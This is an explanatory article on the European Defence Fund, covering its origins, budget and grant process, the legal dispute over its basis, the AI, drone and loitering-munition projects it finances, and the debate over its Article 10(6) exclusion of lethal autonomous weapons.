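# European Defence Fund financing of military AI and autonomy

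## What is the European Defence Fund, and how does it choose projects?

The European Defence Fund (EDF) is the European Union's grant programme for joint military research and development. It runs from 2021 to 2027 with a budget of about €7.3 billion, and the European Commission manages it through its Directorate-General for Defence Industry and Space (DG DEFIS). The Fund pays companies, research institutes and universities from several countries to work together on equipment that national armed forces may buy later, but it does not buy weapons itself. Its projects include artificial intelligence, drones, uncrewed vehicles and counter-drone systems. Its founding law bars funding for certain lethal autonomous weapons, and the Commission reviews proposals for ethical problems before it signs a grant.

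### Origins

The EU had no defence research programme of its own until 2017. In 2015 Elżbieta Bieńkowska, then the commissioner for industry, convened a Group of Personalities to advise on a first trial. The Group included the chief executives of four large defence companies (Indra, MBDA, Saab and Airbus) and of TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, according to the European Defence Agency (2015), the EU body through which governments cooperate on armaments. Statewatch's *High-level group of personalities on defence research* (2015) also lists Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, as a member. In February 2016 the Group recommended a research programme of at least €3.5 billion, according to Agence Europe's *Group of personalities recommends substantial defence research budget* (2016). Introducing the report of the Group of Personalities (2016), Bieńkowska called the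 Group "critical in helping to shape the Commission's plans".

The Commission published a European Defence Action Plan that November and tested the idea in two smaller programmes. The Preparatory Action on Defence Research (PADR) had €90 million for research from 2017 to 2019. The European Defence Industrial Development Programme (EDIDP) had €500 million for development in 2019 and 2020. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) established the full Fund.

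Critics say the arms lobby designed its own subsidy. Finabel (2023), a Brussels centre that works for European land forces, cites the scholar Raluca Csernatoni for the view that expert groups of this type were at the forefront of EU defence research funding. It traces the practice to 2003, when the Commission appointed eight industry representatives to a similar group for security research. The criticism has considerable merit. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) repeatedly cites the Group's report, including to justify the size of the research budget. The Group had also complained that a flat 25% for overheads was too low for defence firms, and the final regulation lets them claim their actual overheads instead. The Group was less successful on funding. The Commission proposed €4.1 billion for research, more than the Group's minimum, but governments and Parliament settled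 on about €2.7 billion.

The Commission's case started from duplication among European manufacturers. They had 36 major weapon platforms and systems in production, against 11 in the United States, although Europe spent about a third as much as the United States on equipment and a seventh as much on research and development. In 2015 only 7.2% of European defence research and technology spending went to joint projects, against an agreed target of 20%. Costs were also outgrowing national budgets. Developing the Eurofighter jet cost its four partner countries more than €20 billion. The Commission argued that companies could not be expected to fill the funding gap, because a firm that sells only to the state will seldom pay for research that may never lead to an order.

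These figures come largely from official statistics and academic work, and they reasonably support the claim that governments were wasting money. It is less certain that a subsidy solves the problem. The impact assessment lists joint projects that went badly, such as the NH90 helicopter, which ended up in 22 versions. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025) estimates that joint research spending rose from about €250 million in 2022 to €580 million in 2025. About €300 million of the 2025 total came from the Fund itself. Other joint research spending grew by only about €30 million, so there is little sign yet that the Fund has led governments to do more joint research outside it.

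### The budget

In 2018 the Commission asked for €13 billion: €4.1 billion for research and €8.9 billion for development, which covers design, prototypes, testing and certification. Governments and Parliament agreed on about €8 billion. The total has changed several times since, and the interim evaluation gives the figures.

| Change | € billion |
|---|---|
| Agreed for 2021–2027 | 8.00 |
| Added through the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform (STEP), an EU scheme for critical technologies | +1.50 |
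| Moved to IRIS², a secure satellite communications programme | −0.40 |
| Moved to ASAP, which supports ammunition production | −0.26 |
| Moved to EDIRPA, which supports joint arms purchases | −0.01 |
| Moved to the European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP) | −1.50 |
| Left for the Fund | 7.33 |

Article 4 of the regulation still puts the budget at €9.453 billion. Legislators last changed that figure in February 2024, when they added STEP's €1.5 billion to the original €7.953 billion. The money actually available is less, because some was transferred to other programmes. Article 4 does not reflect those transfers, and an amendment of December 2025 left the figure unchanged. The Commission had committed almost €6.5 billion of the available money by 2026, according to the European Commission's *The European Defence Fund in detail*.

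### From a priority to a payment

If several armies want an uncrewed vehicle to carry supplies to the front, their governments first have to agree that they share the need. They do this mainly through the Capability Development Plan, a list of common military priorities that the European Defence Agency draws up with them. DG DEFIS then works with national experts to turn such priorities into topics for a yearly work programme, with a budget and, where useful, a description of what the equipment should be able to do.

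A committee of member state representatives votes on the work programme by qualified majority. Norway, which takes part in the Fund, is also represented, and the European Defence Agency attends as an observer. Under Article 34 of the Fund's regulation, the Commission cannot adopt the programme if the committee fails to reach an opinion. This gives the committee more power than many others, because ordinary EU rules often let the Commission go ahead without an opinion. The 2026 work programme, which the Commission adopted in December 2025, covers 31 topics and has a budget of €1 billion.

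Companies and institutes then answer a call for proposals. A consortium normally needs at least three organisations from three countries, and a parent company cannot meet the requirement with its own subsidiaries. The average consortium has 19 participants from eight countries. Independent experts score each proposal on whether it improves on existing equipment, strengthens European industry and reduces its dependence on outside suppliers, brings smaller firms into cross-border work, and has a sound plan. The Commission recruits these experts from ministries, universities, research institutes and the defence industry itself. It must ensure that none has a conflict of interest, but outsiders cannot check this because the Commission keeps the list of experts secret.

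About 32% of proposals succeed. The committee votes again on the awards, and DG DEFIS usually signs the grants by the end of the year after the call. It manages most projects itself and hands 18% to the European Defence Agency or to OCCAR, an intergovernmental organisation for joint armament projects. In exceptional cases the Commission can skip the competition, as it did when it awarded €80 million for a study of a hypersonic missile interceptor. The first projects began only in early 2023, and none had finished when the Commission evaluated the Fund in 2025.

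In *European support to the defence industry*, Brehon (2025), a former budget adviser to the French Senate, doubts that this procedure serves the armies. Brehon suspects that the committee spreads awards so that no country feels forgotten, but infers this from the distribution of lead partners across countries and offers it as one of three hypotheses. Brehon also quotes an insider who says success mostly reflects a company's ability to cope with the bureaucracy. The Commission replies that armed forces' needs drive the programme. Both may be right, since armies can shape the topics while national politics affects who wins.

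### Who pays for what

The Fund can cover all eligible costs of research, feasibility studies and design. The basic limit is 80% for testing and certification and 20% for prototypes. Development projects can earn bonuses that raise these basic limits.

If the prototype of the supply vehicle costs €50 million, the Fund would pay €10 million at the basic rate of 20%. The rate rises by 10 percentage points if the vehicle belongs to a project under Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), a framework in which willing EU states develop military capabilities together. It rises by another 10 points if at least 15% of the costs go to mid-sized firms, which are too big to count as small businesses but have no more than 3,000 employees. With both increases, the rate is 40% and the Fund pays €20 million.

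Small firms can raise the funding rate further, especially if they come from different countries than the large partners. If small firms from other countries received a tenth of the prototype's budget, the formula would add another 20 points. But all bonuses together are capped at 35 points, so the Fund would pay 55%, or €27.5 million.

If the EU pays 40%, the consortium has to find the other €30 million from governments or its own funds. It must also provide documents showing that at least two states intend to buy the vehicle or use its technology, and that the states involved have agreed on common technical specifications. These conditions are meant to prevent another NH90. However, the European Commission conceded in *The European Defence Fund* (2025) that some projects still lacked their full co-financing several years after they had started, partly because governments struggled to agree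 on who may use the results. When the EU pays less than half of a project's costs, the Commission may pay a lump sum, or pay as the consortium reaches agreed milestones, instead of reimbursing actual costs.

### Disruptive technologies and small firms

The regulation reserves between 4% and 8% of the budget for "disruptive" technologies, those that could change how armed forces fight or make existing equipment obsolete. Proposals in these calls need only two organisations from two different countries. By the time of the interim evaluation, disruptive technologies had received 4.3% of the money awarded, near the bottom of the range. The 2026 programme sets aside about €60 million for them, or 6% of that year's budget.

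Those calls form part of the EU Defence Innovation Scheme (EUDIS), which receives about €1.5 billion, a fifth of the Fund, and is meant for companies that have never worked for an army. Some of its calls let small firms propose projects on any subject, and others fund projects that adapt civilian EU research results to military use. Start-ups can also get coaching, introductions to investors and places in hackathons. Some larger projects can pass part of their grant on to small firms that would struggle with a full application. The Defence Equity Facility is for companies that need capital more than a grant. Through it, the European Investment Fund, an EU-backed investor, puts money into private equity and venture capital funds, which buy stakes in defence technology firms.

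### Foreign-controlled companies

Recipients of money from the Fund must be based in the EU or an associated country and do the funded work there. In practice, Norway has been the only associated country. The December 2025 amendment opened the Fund to Ukraine, but the Commission's guidance for the 2026 calls still listed only Norway.

A company controlled by an outside country or its firms, such as the European subsidiary of an American manufacturer, may take part only if its host government approves guarantees that the foreign owner cannot obstruct the project, see its sensitive information or control its results. Outside partners may also join without EU money, provided this does not harm European security interests.

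The United States objected while the EU was still negotiating these rules. On 1 May 2019, senior officials Ellen Lord of the Pentagon and Andrea Thompson of the State Department wrote to Mogherini that they were "deeply concerned". Breaking Defense's *State, DoD Letter Warns European Union to Open Defense Contracts, Or Else* (2019) reported that they hinted at restrictions on American purchases of European equipment. According to DW, they called the draft rules "a dramatic reversal" of three decades of transatlantic integration.

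Mogherini answered that the EU had no "buy European" law and that about 81% of international contracts in Europe went to US firms, according to SpaceWar. Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's defence minister, added that Europeans were only doing what Washington had long asked of them. The European External Action Service's *Your requests for Access to documents of 16 May 2019* (2019) confirms that a formal reply followed on 16 May. Mogherini's figure concerned arms purchases, so it did not fully address the complaint about research grants. The rules have not excluded companies under foreign control, which take part in 24% of the Fund's projects.

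### The legal dispute

The European Defence Fund is based on the industry (Article 173) and research (Articles 182, 183 and 188) provisions of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. That treaty covers ordinary policies, on which Parliament legislates together with the governments. The EU's other main treaty, the Treaty on European Union, contains the rules on foreign and defence policy, where governments generally decide by unanimity. Its Article 41(2) keeps "expenditure arising from operations having military or defence implications" out of the EU budget, so whether the EU may run such a fund depends on which treaty applies.

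Fischer-Lescano (2018) argued against this in *Legal Issues Relating to the Establishment of a European Defence Fund (EDF)*, an opinion for the Left group in the European Parliament. EU courts choose the legal basis of a law by its main aim, and Fischer-Lescano found much to suggest that the Fund's main aim is defence, including its name, the draft's requirement that projects serve the Union's security and defence interests, and the Commission's presentation of new technology as a means to "strategic autonomy". Even if the aim were industrial, Fischer-Lescano argued, Articles 42 and 45 of the Treaty on European Union already give the support of defence research and industry to the European Defence Agency. A specific rule takes precedence over a general one, and Article 40 forbids the EU to use its ordinary powers to bypass the defence chapter. The Fund would then fall under the defence rules,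 and the member states would have to pay for it outside the EU budget.

In its impact assessment, the Commission argues that the Fund's aim and content are to make an industry more competitive, which is the purpose of Article 173. Decisions to launch weapons programmes stay with national governments. Parts of the adopted regulation fit this reading, since it excludes the production and use of weapons from development projects and gives the EU no ownership of the resulting products.

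The argument over Article 41(2) depends largely on the meaning of "operations". If it means military missions, a grant to a laboratory is not one, and the Commission's position looks strong. Fischer-Lescano reads the word far more broadly. The argument about the main aim is harder for the Commission to answer, because it wrote in its 2025 report that the Fund will succeed if member states buy what it helps to develop. But governments are the arms industry's main customers, so any policy that helped the industry sell more would look much the same.

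Scholars tend to treat the Fund as one step in a longer change. *Financing European Defence*, an article in the journal European Papers, describes how the EU has lifted budgetary "taboos" one after another since 2017, and Finabel (2026) describes the EU as stretching its legal boundaries under pressure from Russia's war. Brehon calls the Fund's industrial basis a "procedural loophole", although he supports the Fund. GUE/NGL, the Left group in the European Parliament, called it a "trick" in a statement.

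A motion for the Bundestag to sue at the EU's Court of Justice failed to win a majority, according to a Bundestag research paper. In June 2021, the parliamentary group of the German party Die Linke turned to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, arguing that the government should not have consented to the regulation establishing the Fund and that the Bundestag should have challenged it. The Bundestag's legal affairs committee was still dealing with the case two years later, according to the *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Rechtsausschusses* (2023). At the Court of Justice, a company or citizen would have to show that the Fund affects them individually. The national governments, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, which created the Fund, would not have to show this.

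## Which AI and autonomous systems has the Fund paid for?

The Fund's first five yearly calls, from 2021 to 2025, awarded about €5.2 billion of EU money to 282 projects, Fiott (2026) calculates in a Vrije Universiteit Brussel policy brief. The 2025 call accounts for 57 of them and €1.07 billion. Roughly two-thirds of the money pays for development and a third for research. Many of the projects have little to do with AI or autonomy, since the Fund also pays for tanks, satellites and medical equipment.

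### Spending on AI

There is no official total for the Fund's spending on AI. The Commission sorts projects by military purpose, under headings such as ground combat, space or sensors, and many projects include AI as one component. In the 2024 call, Finland's Patria won €44.9 million for AI-WASP under the heading of command and surveillance. The German start-up SE3 Labs won €4.7 million for COP-GPT in a call open to small firms on any subject. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 24.9.2025* (2025) lists both grants but does not show how much of each pays for AI.

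The available figures are partial. The European Commission's *From AI to Quantum* (2025) puts spending on drones and counter-drone systems at close to €1 billion, including money from before the Fund. It also forecasts that more than 10% of the Fund's budget will go to "information superiority", which means collecting and using battlefield data better than the enemy. The Commission's interim evaluation gives a lower share, 8.5% (€458 million), for the 2021–2025 work programmes. Digital transformation, another heading that covers AI, received €204 million.

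These sums cannot be added up to give a figure for AI, because some of the drones have a human pilot on the ground and information superiority includes ordinary communications equipment. The European Commission's *EDF 2025 Call Results* reports a narrower figure of close to €27 million for systems that let people and AI converse while protecting sensitive data. These systems are meant to help with intelligence gathering, operational planning and tactical decisions (European Commission, 2025).

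### Vehicles, vessels and aircraft

Several of the best-known projects began under the precursor programmes, PADR and EDIDP, and some continued under the Fund. The table lists the main machines.

| Project | Paid for by | EU money (€ million) | Lead | Is it a weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCEAN2020, naval surveillance | PADR | about 35 | Leonardo (Italy) | No |
| iMUGS, ground vehicle | EDIDP | about 31 | Milrem (Estonia) | No, but the vehicle can carry one |
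| iMUGS2, ground vehicles | The Fund, 2024 call | 50 | Milrem (Estonia) | No, but such vehicles can carry one |
| Eurodrone, surveillance aircraft | EDIDP, then the Fund | 100 + 100 | Airbus (Germany) | It can carry weapons |
| JEY-CUAS, counter-drone system | EDIDP | about 13.5 | Leonardo (Italy) | Yes, a defensive one |
| EUROSWEEP, minesweeping | The Fund, 2024 call | 29 | Norwegian Defence Research Establishment | No |
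| NINJA2, intelligent munitions | The Fund, 2024 call | 30 | Rheinmetall (Germany) | Part of one |

OCEAN2020 received more than a third of PADR's budget. Leonardo and its partners connected uncrewed aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles to naval ships and command centres, and combined their data into one picture of the sea. They tested this in the Mediterranean in 2019 and in the Baltic in 2021. The uncrewed systems helped navies find and follow ships, and the project did not develop weapons for these systems.

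In iMUGS, Milrem and its partners worked on a tracked vehicle that carries supplies or wounded soldiers. The vehicle already existed, and the EU paid mainly for functions that let it drive itself and move in a group with others. The follow-up, iMUGS2, is to test uncrewed ground vehicles, according to Defense News (2025). Its grant of about €50 million covers 91% of the total cost of €54.9 million. A rival bid from the Spanish company Sener, COMBATS, also asked for €50 million and ended up on the reserve list. Neither iMUGS project is a weapon in itself, but Milrem also sells the vehicle with a remote-controlled gun, and the self-driving functions can be used on that version too.

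Eurodrone has received €200 million from the EU, more than any other project in the table. It is a large uncrewed aircraft for long surveillance flights, but it is not especially autonomous, because pilots fly it from the ground. Airbus builds it with Leonardo and Dassault for Germany, France, Italy and Spain, which ordered 20 systems in 2022. It has not yet entered service. The Commission calls it a remedy for a "critical capability shortfall", because European forces have no comparable aircraft of their own. The four governments are paying far more for it than the EU is.

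EUROSWEEP is developing an uncrewed system that sweeps for naval mines, so that crews don't have to enter minefields. A government research institute leads the project, which is unusual for a development project of this size. A competing proposal from the Italian shipbuilder Fincantieri went to the reserve list.

The Fund also pays for smaller drones and the software that guides them. In the 2024 call, consortia led by Romanian and Latvian companies won €11.0 million and €10.1 million to develop small surveillance drones. Four research teams received about €5 million each to help drones navigate when satellite signals fail, as they often do under enemy jamming. The teams compete in a common technical challenge, for which the Netherlands Aerospace Centre received another €7.0 million. The navigation research makes drones more independent but gives them no role in choosing targets, although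 attack drones could also use it.

The French company Magellium led ALTISS, a project from the Fund's 2021 call. Its long-endurance drones work as a group to share surveillance that would otherwise need several crews. The Brussels Times' *EU-funded drone swarms promise faster threat detection* reports that the project ended in December 2025. The drones collect information to protect troops and are not weapons.

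### Counter-drone systems and recognition software

A counter-drone system has to detect a small aircraft, work out whether it is hostile and stop it, often within seconds. Stopping the drone is the step that makes the system a weapon. Automatic detection matters more here than in most other fields, because a person may not have time to examine every object on a screen. JEY-CUAS designed a modular counter-drone system, so that armies could add new sensors or ways of stopping drones as the threat changed. A follow-up, E-CUAS, won funding in the Fund's 2023 call. The Fund also supports better radars. The Spanish company Indra leads one such project, SCEPTER, which won €35.0 million in the 2024 call.

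AI4DEF, an EDIDP project led by Denmark's Terma, developed software for surveillance and for recognising threats. FaRADAI, from the Fund's own 2021 call, works on AI methods that need less data and still give reliable results when conditions change. AI usually learns to recognise an object from thousands of examples, but an army may have only a few pictures of a new enemy vehicle.

Neither project builds a weapon, but software that recognises a tank in a video can warn soldiers about it or help them aim at it. How such a project is classified therefore depends on what an army later connects the software to, which the Fund does not control.

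### Drones that attack

The projects closest to autonomous strike come from the 2025 call. Defense News (2026) names four that deal with loitering munitions and cheap attack drones: EURODAMM, LUMINA, SKYRAPTOR and TALON. A loitering munition is a flying weapon that can circle over an area until it has a target, then destroys itself in the attack. The Commission set aside €49 million for the topic and capped each grant at €9.8 million. The consortia must build and test prototypes, normally within two years.

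The Commission asked for weapons with ranges from 5 km to 200 km that can fly, find targets and attack autonomously, even while an enemy jams their signals. The weapons must remain under meaningful human control, and the Commission ruled out fully autonomous ones. It also wanted designs that can attack in swarms, with decoys among the real weapons to overwhelm air defences. Ideally, the system would need less than one operator per shot.

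These requirements are hard to reconcile. A soldier in charge of a swarm has less time for each attack than one who steers a single drone and can look at its target until the last moment. Human control is still possible, since the soldier could approve a group of targets in advance. Whether the exclusion of autonomous weapons applies therefore depends partly on what "control" means.

Two research projects from the 2024 call concern related technology. NINJA2 studies intelligent weapons and ammunition for ground forces. GARUDA, led by the French aerospace research office ONERA, received €9.6 million for work on uncrewed combat aircraft that would operate with crewed ones. Both projects are at an earlier stage than the loitering munitions, and neither grant pays for a finished weapon.

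### What has reached armed forces

Most of the results so far come from the precursor programmes. The European Commission reported in 2025 that the iMUGS vehicle was being used in Ukraine to clear minefields, evacuate casualties and carry supplies. It also reported that Ukrainian forces were using surveillance and threat recognition tools from AI4DEF.

The vehicle used in iMUGS existed before the project, so its presence in Ukraine does not prove that the autonomous functions are in use there. The Commission does not say whether the vehicles drive themselves or how many there are. The claim about AI4DEF is more direct than the one about iMUGS because it concerns software that came out of the project, but the Commission gives no details of how well the software works.

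The evidence is firmer at sea, where the Belgian and Dutch navies ordered 12 minehunting ships that use uncrewed systems from two EU-funded projects, MIRICLE and E=MCM. More generally, half of the governments the Commission consulted said they were already buying results of the Fund or its precursors, or probably would soon. The rest said it was too early to tell. More than half of the EDIDP projects later received money from the Fund, which gives them a better chance of reaching an army but does not show that an army wants the product.

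Delays in national co-financing are a serious obstacle, and governments and companies have had to contribute more as projects have moved from studies to prototypes. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) notes the evaluation's warning that unstable co-financing could limit the Fund's long-term value.

Outsiders can learn little about how individual projects have performed. Fiott found no public data on their status or success and called on the European Commission to be more open. The Commission cites the projects' late start and the confidentiality of defence companies' data. Both reasons are plausible, but it could publish whether a project met its main goals without revealing how the equipment works. The Commission has also had trouble getting information itself, and when it asked participants about patents from their projects, none answered the question.

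In Special Report 10/2023, the European Court of Auditors found that PADR had provided some lessons, but that time pressure and limited results had reduced its value as a test for higher EU defence spending. It also found that the EU lacked a long-term strategy for the Fund. The dates support the criticism about time pressure, because the Fund's regulation became law in April 2021, four months before OCEAN2020 held its Baltic trial, so lawmakers could not have known how PADR's largest project would end. The interim evaluation of 2025 covers the Fund more widely, but the Commission carried it out itself.

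### The effect of the war in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made cheap drones far more important to European armies, and the Fund gradually changed its calls for proposals to reflect this. Defense News treats the four loitering munition projects as the clearest sign of the change. Fiott sees more continuity, with steady investment in most fields and a clear rise in importance only for underwater warfare, quantum technology, and air and missile defence. The Fund had no underwater warfare projects before the invasion and started six afterwards.

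Fiott also points to ground combat, where the number of projects rose from five before the war to 15 in 2023–2025. That comparison is less convincing, because the Fund had held only one call before the invasion and the 15 projects came from three calls, so the rate stayed at five per call. The kinds of project have changed more than the number per call, and ground combat now includes cheap drones that attack in large numbers as well as armoured vehicles.

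The 2025 call also allowed Ukrainian companies to work as subcontractors or receive small grants through the main consortia. The STRATUS project, which will use AI to protect drone swarms against cyberattacks, has a Ukrainian subcontractor. The Brussels Times' *EU defence fund channels €1 billion into drones, cyber and Eastern Flank* (2026) reports that the loitering munition projects will offer up to €60,000 each to start-ups and small firms, including Ukrainian ones. That is very little for developing a weapon, but it can pay for a test or bring a useful idea from the front into a larger project. The Commission planned to sign the main grant agreements by the end of 2026, so these projects are only starting.

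The European Commission's main priorities for the 2026 call include a semi-autonomous vessel, a missile interceptor, a battle tank and a rocket launcher. The Fund was already supporting work on mid-size semi-autonomous ships. The call also covers swarms of small robots and drones that give soldiers a better picture of their surroundings.

Companies submitted 612 proposals for the €1 billion available in 2026, according to *EDF* (2026), a report by the German defence news site hartpunkt. The Fund received 410 proposals in 2025 and about 140 in 2021. In 2025, 14% of proposals succeeded, compared with the average of 32% that the Commission gave for earlier calls. If the 2026 call funds about 60 projects, as in 2025, roughly one proposal in ten will succeed.

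### Who takes part

Large defence companies appear most often. Over the five calls, Fiott counts 105 participations for Thales of France, 75 for Leonardo and 68 for Indra. Research organisations follow, with 60 for Germany's Fraunhofer, 50 for TNO of the Netherlands and 47 for the Austrian Institute of Technology. Indra, Saab and TNO, whose chief executives sat in the Group of Personalities, are among the six most frequent participants. This fits the criticism of the Group, but organisations of their size and experience would probably have done well under most rules. The figures count projects, so they do not show who received the most money.

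France has the most participants, with 588 over the five calls, ahead of Italy (497), Germany (474) and Spain (467). Fiott adds up the yearly figures to get these totals, so a company that took part in several calls is counted more than once. France also led 72 projects, about a quarter of the total. Spain led 48 and Greece 32, while Germany led 21 despite its much larger arms industry. Estonia led nine. Malta is the only EU country with no participants.

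Brehon suspects that one reason for this pattern is a wish to spread awards among countries. Fiott's simpler explanation for part of it is that some companies have enough national orders or foreign partners and see little reason to apply. The Fund is much more attractive to countries with small research budgets. In its first year, it gave organisations in 15 countries about as much as their governments spent on defence research and development, or more. These countries included Estonia and Greece, but also Italy and Spain.

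Small firms made up 43% of the different organisations in the first three calls and received around 20% of the money, or €577 million. In 2025 they made up 38% of participants and received about 21% of the money. Most small firms work in larger projects alongside big companies, and only about a quarter of their participations come from calls without a set theme. In the 2023 projects, 286 organisations had never taken part in the Fund or its precursors.

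## Which autonomous weapons may the Fund not pay for?

The Fund may not pay to develop lethal autonomous weapons that attack people without the possibility of meaningful human control. This exclusion is in Article 10(6) of Regulation (EU) 2021/697, the Fund's founding law. Later amendments did not change the exclusion.

Article 10(6) begins with a general rule that the Fund cannot support products or technologies that international law prohibits, such as chemical weapons. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the lawmakers added a separate paragraph for them. It makes a project ineligible only if the weapon meets all of these conditions:

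- It is lethal.
- It is autonomous.
- It attacks humans.
- Nobody could exercise meaningful control over its "selection and engagement decisions", meaning which target it chooses and whether it attacks.

If one condition is missing, the exclusion does not apply. The Fund may also pay for early warning systems and "countermeasures for defensive purposes", such as weapons that shoot down incoming missiles.

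The regulation does not define "lethal autonomous weapon" or "meaningful human control", although Article 2 defines 24 other terms. Its definition of "control" covers only power over a company or other organisation. Santopinto (2024), in *The EU, Artificial Military Intelligence and Autonomous Lethal Weapons*, a paper for the French institute IRIS, notes that the Commission and the Council have not adopted a definition of these weapons elsewhere either. The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A weapon that a supervisor can stop may meet that definition and still be eligible for the Fund. In practice, the Commission has to decide what the terms mean when it reviews a proposal.

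### How the wording changed

The Commission's 2018 proposal contained no ban on funding autonomous weapons. It mentioned them only in a recital, an introductory passage that explains a law's rules but does not create any. The recital referred to products designed for lethal strikes "without any human control over the engagement decisions" and made their eligibility depend on developments in international law. As there was no treaty on such weapons, the Fund could have paid for them. Anna Turek, a data protection lawyer at the European Parliament, traces what happened next in a 2024 discussion paper for Article 36, a non-profit that works to reduce harm from weapons.

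Parliament wanted a binding rule. In September 2018 it had passed a resolution calling for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, with 82% of the vote according to the Dutch peace organisation PAX. The resolution described these as weapons that choose and attack "individual targets" without meaningful human control over either step. Parliament then used the same description in its amendment to the Fund's regulation. That version would have made such weapons ineligible whatever their targets, including a weapon that picked out tanks by itself.

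The final text is binding, as Parliament wanted, but it is much narrower than the amendment:

- **"The possibility for" human control.** Parliament's version required a person to have control. Under the final text, it may be enough that a person could have it, even if the weapon can also find and kill people by itself.
- **"Against humans".** These words release weapons that attack only objects, such as radars, empty vehicles and other drones.
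- **No mention of "individual" targets.** A soldier who approves a group of targets, or perhaps everything of a certain type in an area, has a better claim to be in control than under Parliament's version.
- **Defensive systems.** Parliament's 2018 resolution had already left automatic air defences out of its definition. The final text protects defensive countermeasures in general.

The negotiators also rewrote the recital. The final version, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476* (2021), repeats the exclusion but drops the Commission's example of lethal strikes. It still makes the eligibility of new products subject to developments in international law, so a future treaty could restrict what the Fund pays for.

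Santopinto writes that governments would have preferred "sufficient" to "meaningful" human control. Parliament therefore got the stronger word, but in most cases whether the Fund may pay for a weapon depends on the surrounding wording.

Parliament's later resolutions are less clear than its 2018 one. In January 2021 it called for a ban on "killer robots" and on weapons without any human control, but accepted lethal autonomous weapons as a last resort under strict human control. Santopinto finds this contradictory and thinks that members softened their position as AI became unavoidable in military affairs. More charitably, Parliament may have wanted to ban unsupervised weapons and restrict the rest, but the resolution uses its terms too loosely to tell. In February 2022 Parliament again insisted on negotiations for a treaty against "fully autonomous weapons". These resolutions are political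 statements and do not change what the Fund may finance.

### Four invented cases

The examples below show where the wording is clear and where it is not. The answers are an interpretation of the text, not official rulings.

An automatic counter-drone gun protects a base by detecting small drones and shooting them down without waiting for a person. It is clearly eligible, because it attacks machines and is a defensive countermeasure. Its eligibility is less certain if it can also fire automatically at soldiers who approach the base. Its maker could call that defence too, and the regulation does not limit countermeasures to those against missiles or drones. Santopinto raises a similar problem with air defences, which can shoot down crewed aircraft. Russia has reportedly also used its S-300 anti-aircraft system against targets on the ground in Ukraine.

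It is unclear whether the Fund may pay for a loitering munition with two modes. Normally, a soldier watches the munition's video and approves each attack. If jamming cuts the connection, the munition can choose and attack a person by itself. The company making it could argue that the supervised mode makes human control possible, which is all the regulation requires. An opponent could reply that the regulation refers to control "when carrying out strikes", and that nobody can control this strike once the connection is lost.

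The company's reading is more literal, but it would make the exclusion very easy to avoid, since almost any drone can carry a camera and a radio. The question matters in practice because the Fund's 2025 call asked for munitions that can attack autonomously despite jamming. Such a munition would clearly be barred if its designers removed the supervised mode and built it to hunt people.

It is also unclear whether the Fund may pay for a munition that recognises crewed vehicles, such as tanks, and attacks them without human approval. The munition does not look for people, but it will probably kill the crew. "Strikes against humans" could mean attacks on anyone the user expects to kill, including a crew, or only attacks in which the weapon identifies a person as its target. The drafting history favours the narrower meaning, because Parliament's version covered every kind of target and the final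 text does not. If that reading is right, the Fund could pay for a weapon that kills several people at once without human approval, as long as they are inside a vehicle.

The Fund can clearly pay for target-recognition software that finds soldiers and vehicles in video, if the company developing it sells it to manufacturers of many different systems. The general rule in Article 10(6) covers prohibited "products and technologies", but the paragraph on autonomy covers only "weapons", and software for general use is not a weapon. The Fund could not pay for the software if the project's purpose were to complete a particular weapon that the exclusion bars. The regulation does not specify how close the connection between the software and the weapon has to be.

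### Is the exclusion worth much?

According to Turek, the regulation is the first binding international law to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons, and it uses meaningful human control as a legal test. All 27 governments voted for it, including some that had opposed that term in international talks. Turek also argues that lawmakers would not have written a separate paragraph if they had thought existing international law was enough.

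Turek accepts that the exclusion has limits, arguing that autonomous weapons that target people raise concerns beyond those raised by weapons that cannot be used with meaningful human control. Turek also warns against treating the wording as "an end point" and recommends that EU officials explain to other governments how they apply the test. That would be useful, since a legal test has little value as a model if nobody outside the Commission knows what passes it.

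Santopinto is much more sceptical, mainly because the regulation requires human "control" rather than a human "decision". If control is enough, companies can use the Fund's money to develop a machine that kills without a person deciding on each attack, as long as a supervisor watches it and intervenes when necessary. Santopinto concludes that the EU could legally finance autonomous lethal technology, though the 2024 paper found no sign that it had done so.

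This argument gives too little weight to the word "meaningful". A supervisor who has two seconds to stop a swarm, or who cannot see what it is attacking, does not have meaningful control. But Santopinto's conclusion does not depend on the difference between control and decision. The words "the possibility for" support it better, because they may allow a weapon to operate without a supervisor if it could also operate with one.

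When the EU was setting up the Fund, PAX warned that it might finance other controversial weapons without parliamentary scrutiny. Parliament does not vote on individual grants.

Turek's case is strongest on the principle. In practice, the exclusion stops a company from using the Fund to develop a weapon that attacks people and that humans cannot control. Few armies are likely to ask for such a weapon, since most would want the option of controlling it. A company that wants to develop autonomous attack functions can usually design them to fall outside the exclusion's wording.

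### What the exclusion leaves alone

The exclusion limits what the Fund can pay for but does not make any weapon illegal. A government can still develop the same weapon with its own budget, buy it from abroad or use it in war. Santopinto notes that an EU-wide ban would need the agreement of all member governments, because they still control weapons policy.

A company can also change a product after the project has ended. Suppose the Fund pays for a drone that needs a soldier's approval for every attack. The company can later use private or national money to remove that requirement. Article 10(6) does not oblige it to keep the original safeguards.

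National governments also control exports, and Articles 20 and 23 of the Fund's regulation do not affect their export policies. To protect European technology from outsiders, a company must notify the Commission before it transfers ownership of the results to a country outside the Fund, and must repay the grant if the transfer harms European security interests or the Fund's objectives. This rule does not cover ordinary sales of the finished weapon, and it applies regardless of how autonomous the weapon is.

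### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. They agreed on eleven non-binding principles, including that the weapons must comply with the laws of war, that humans must remain responsible for using them, and that states must check whether new weapons are legal. Santopinto considers the principles vague.

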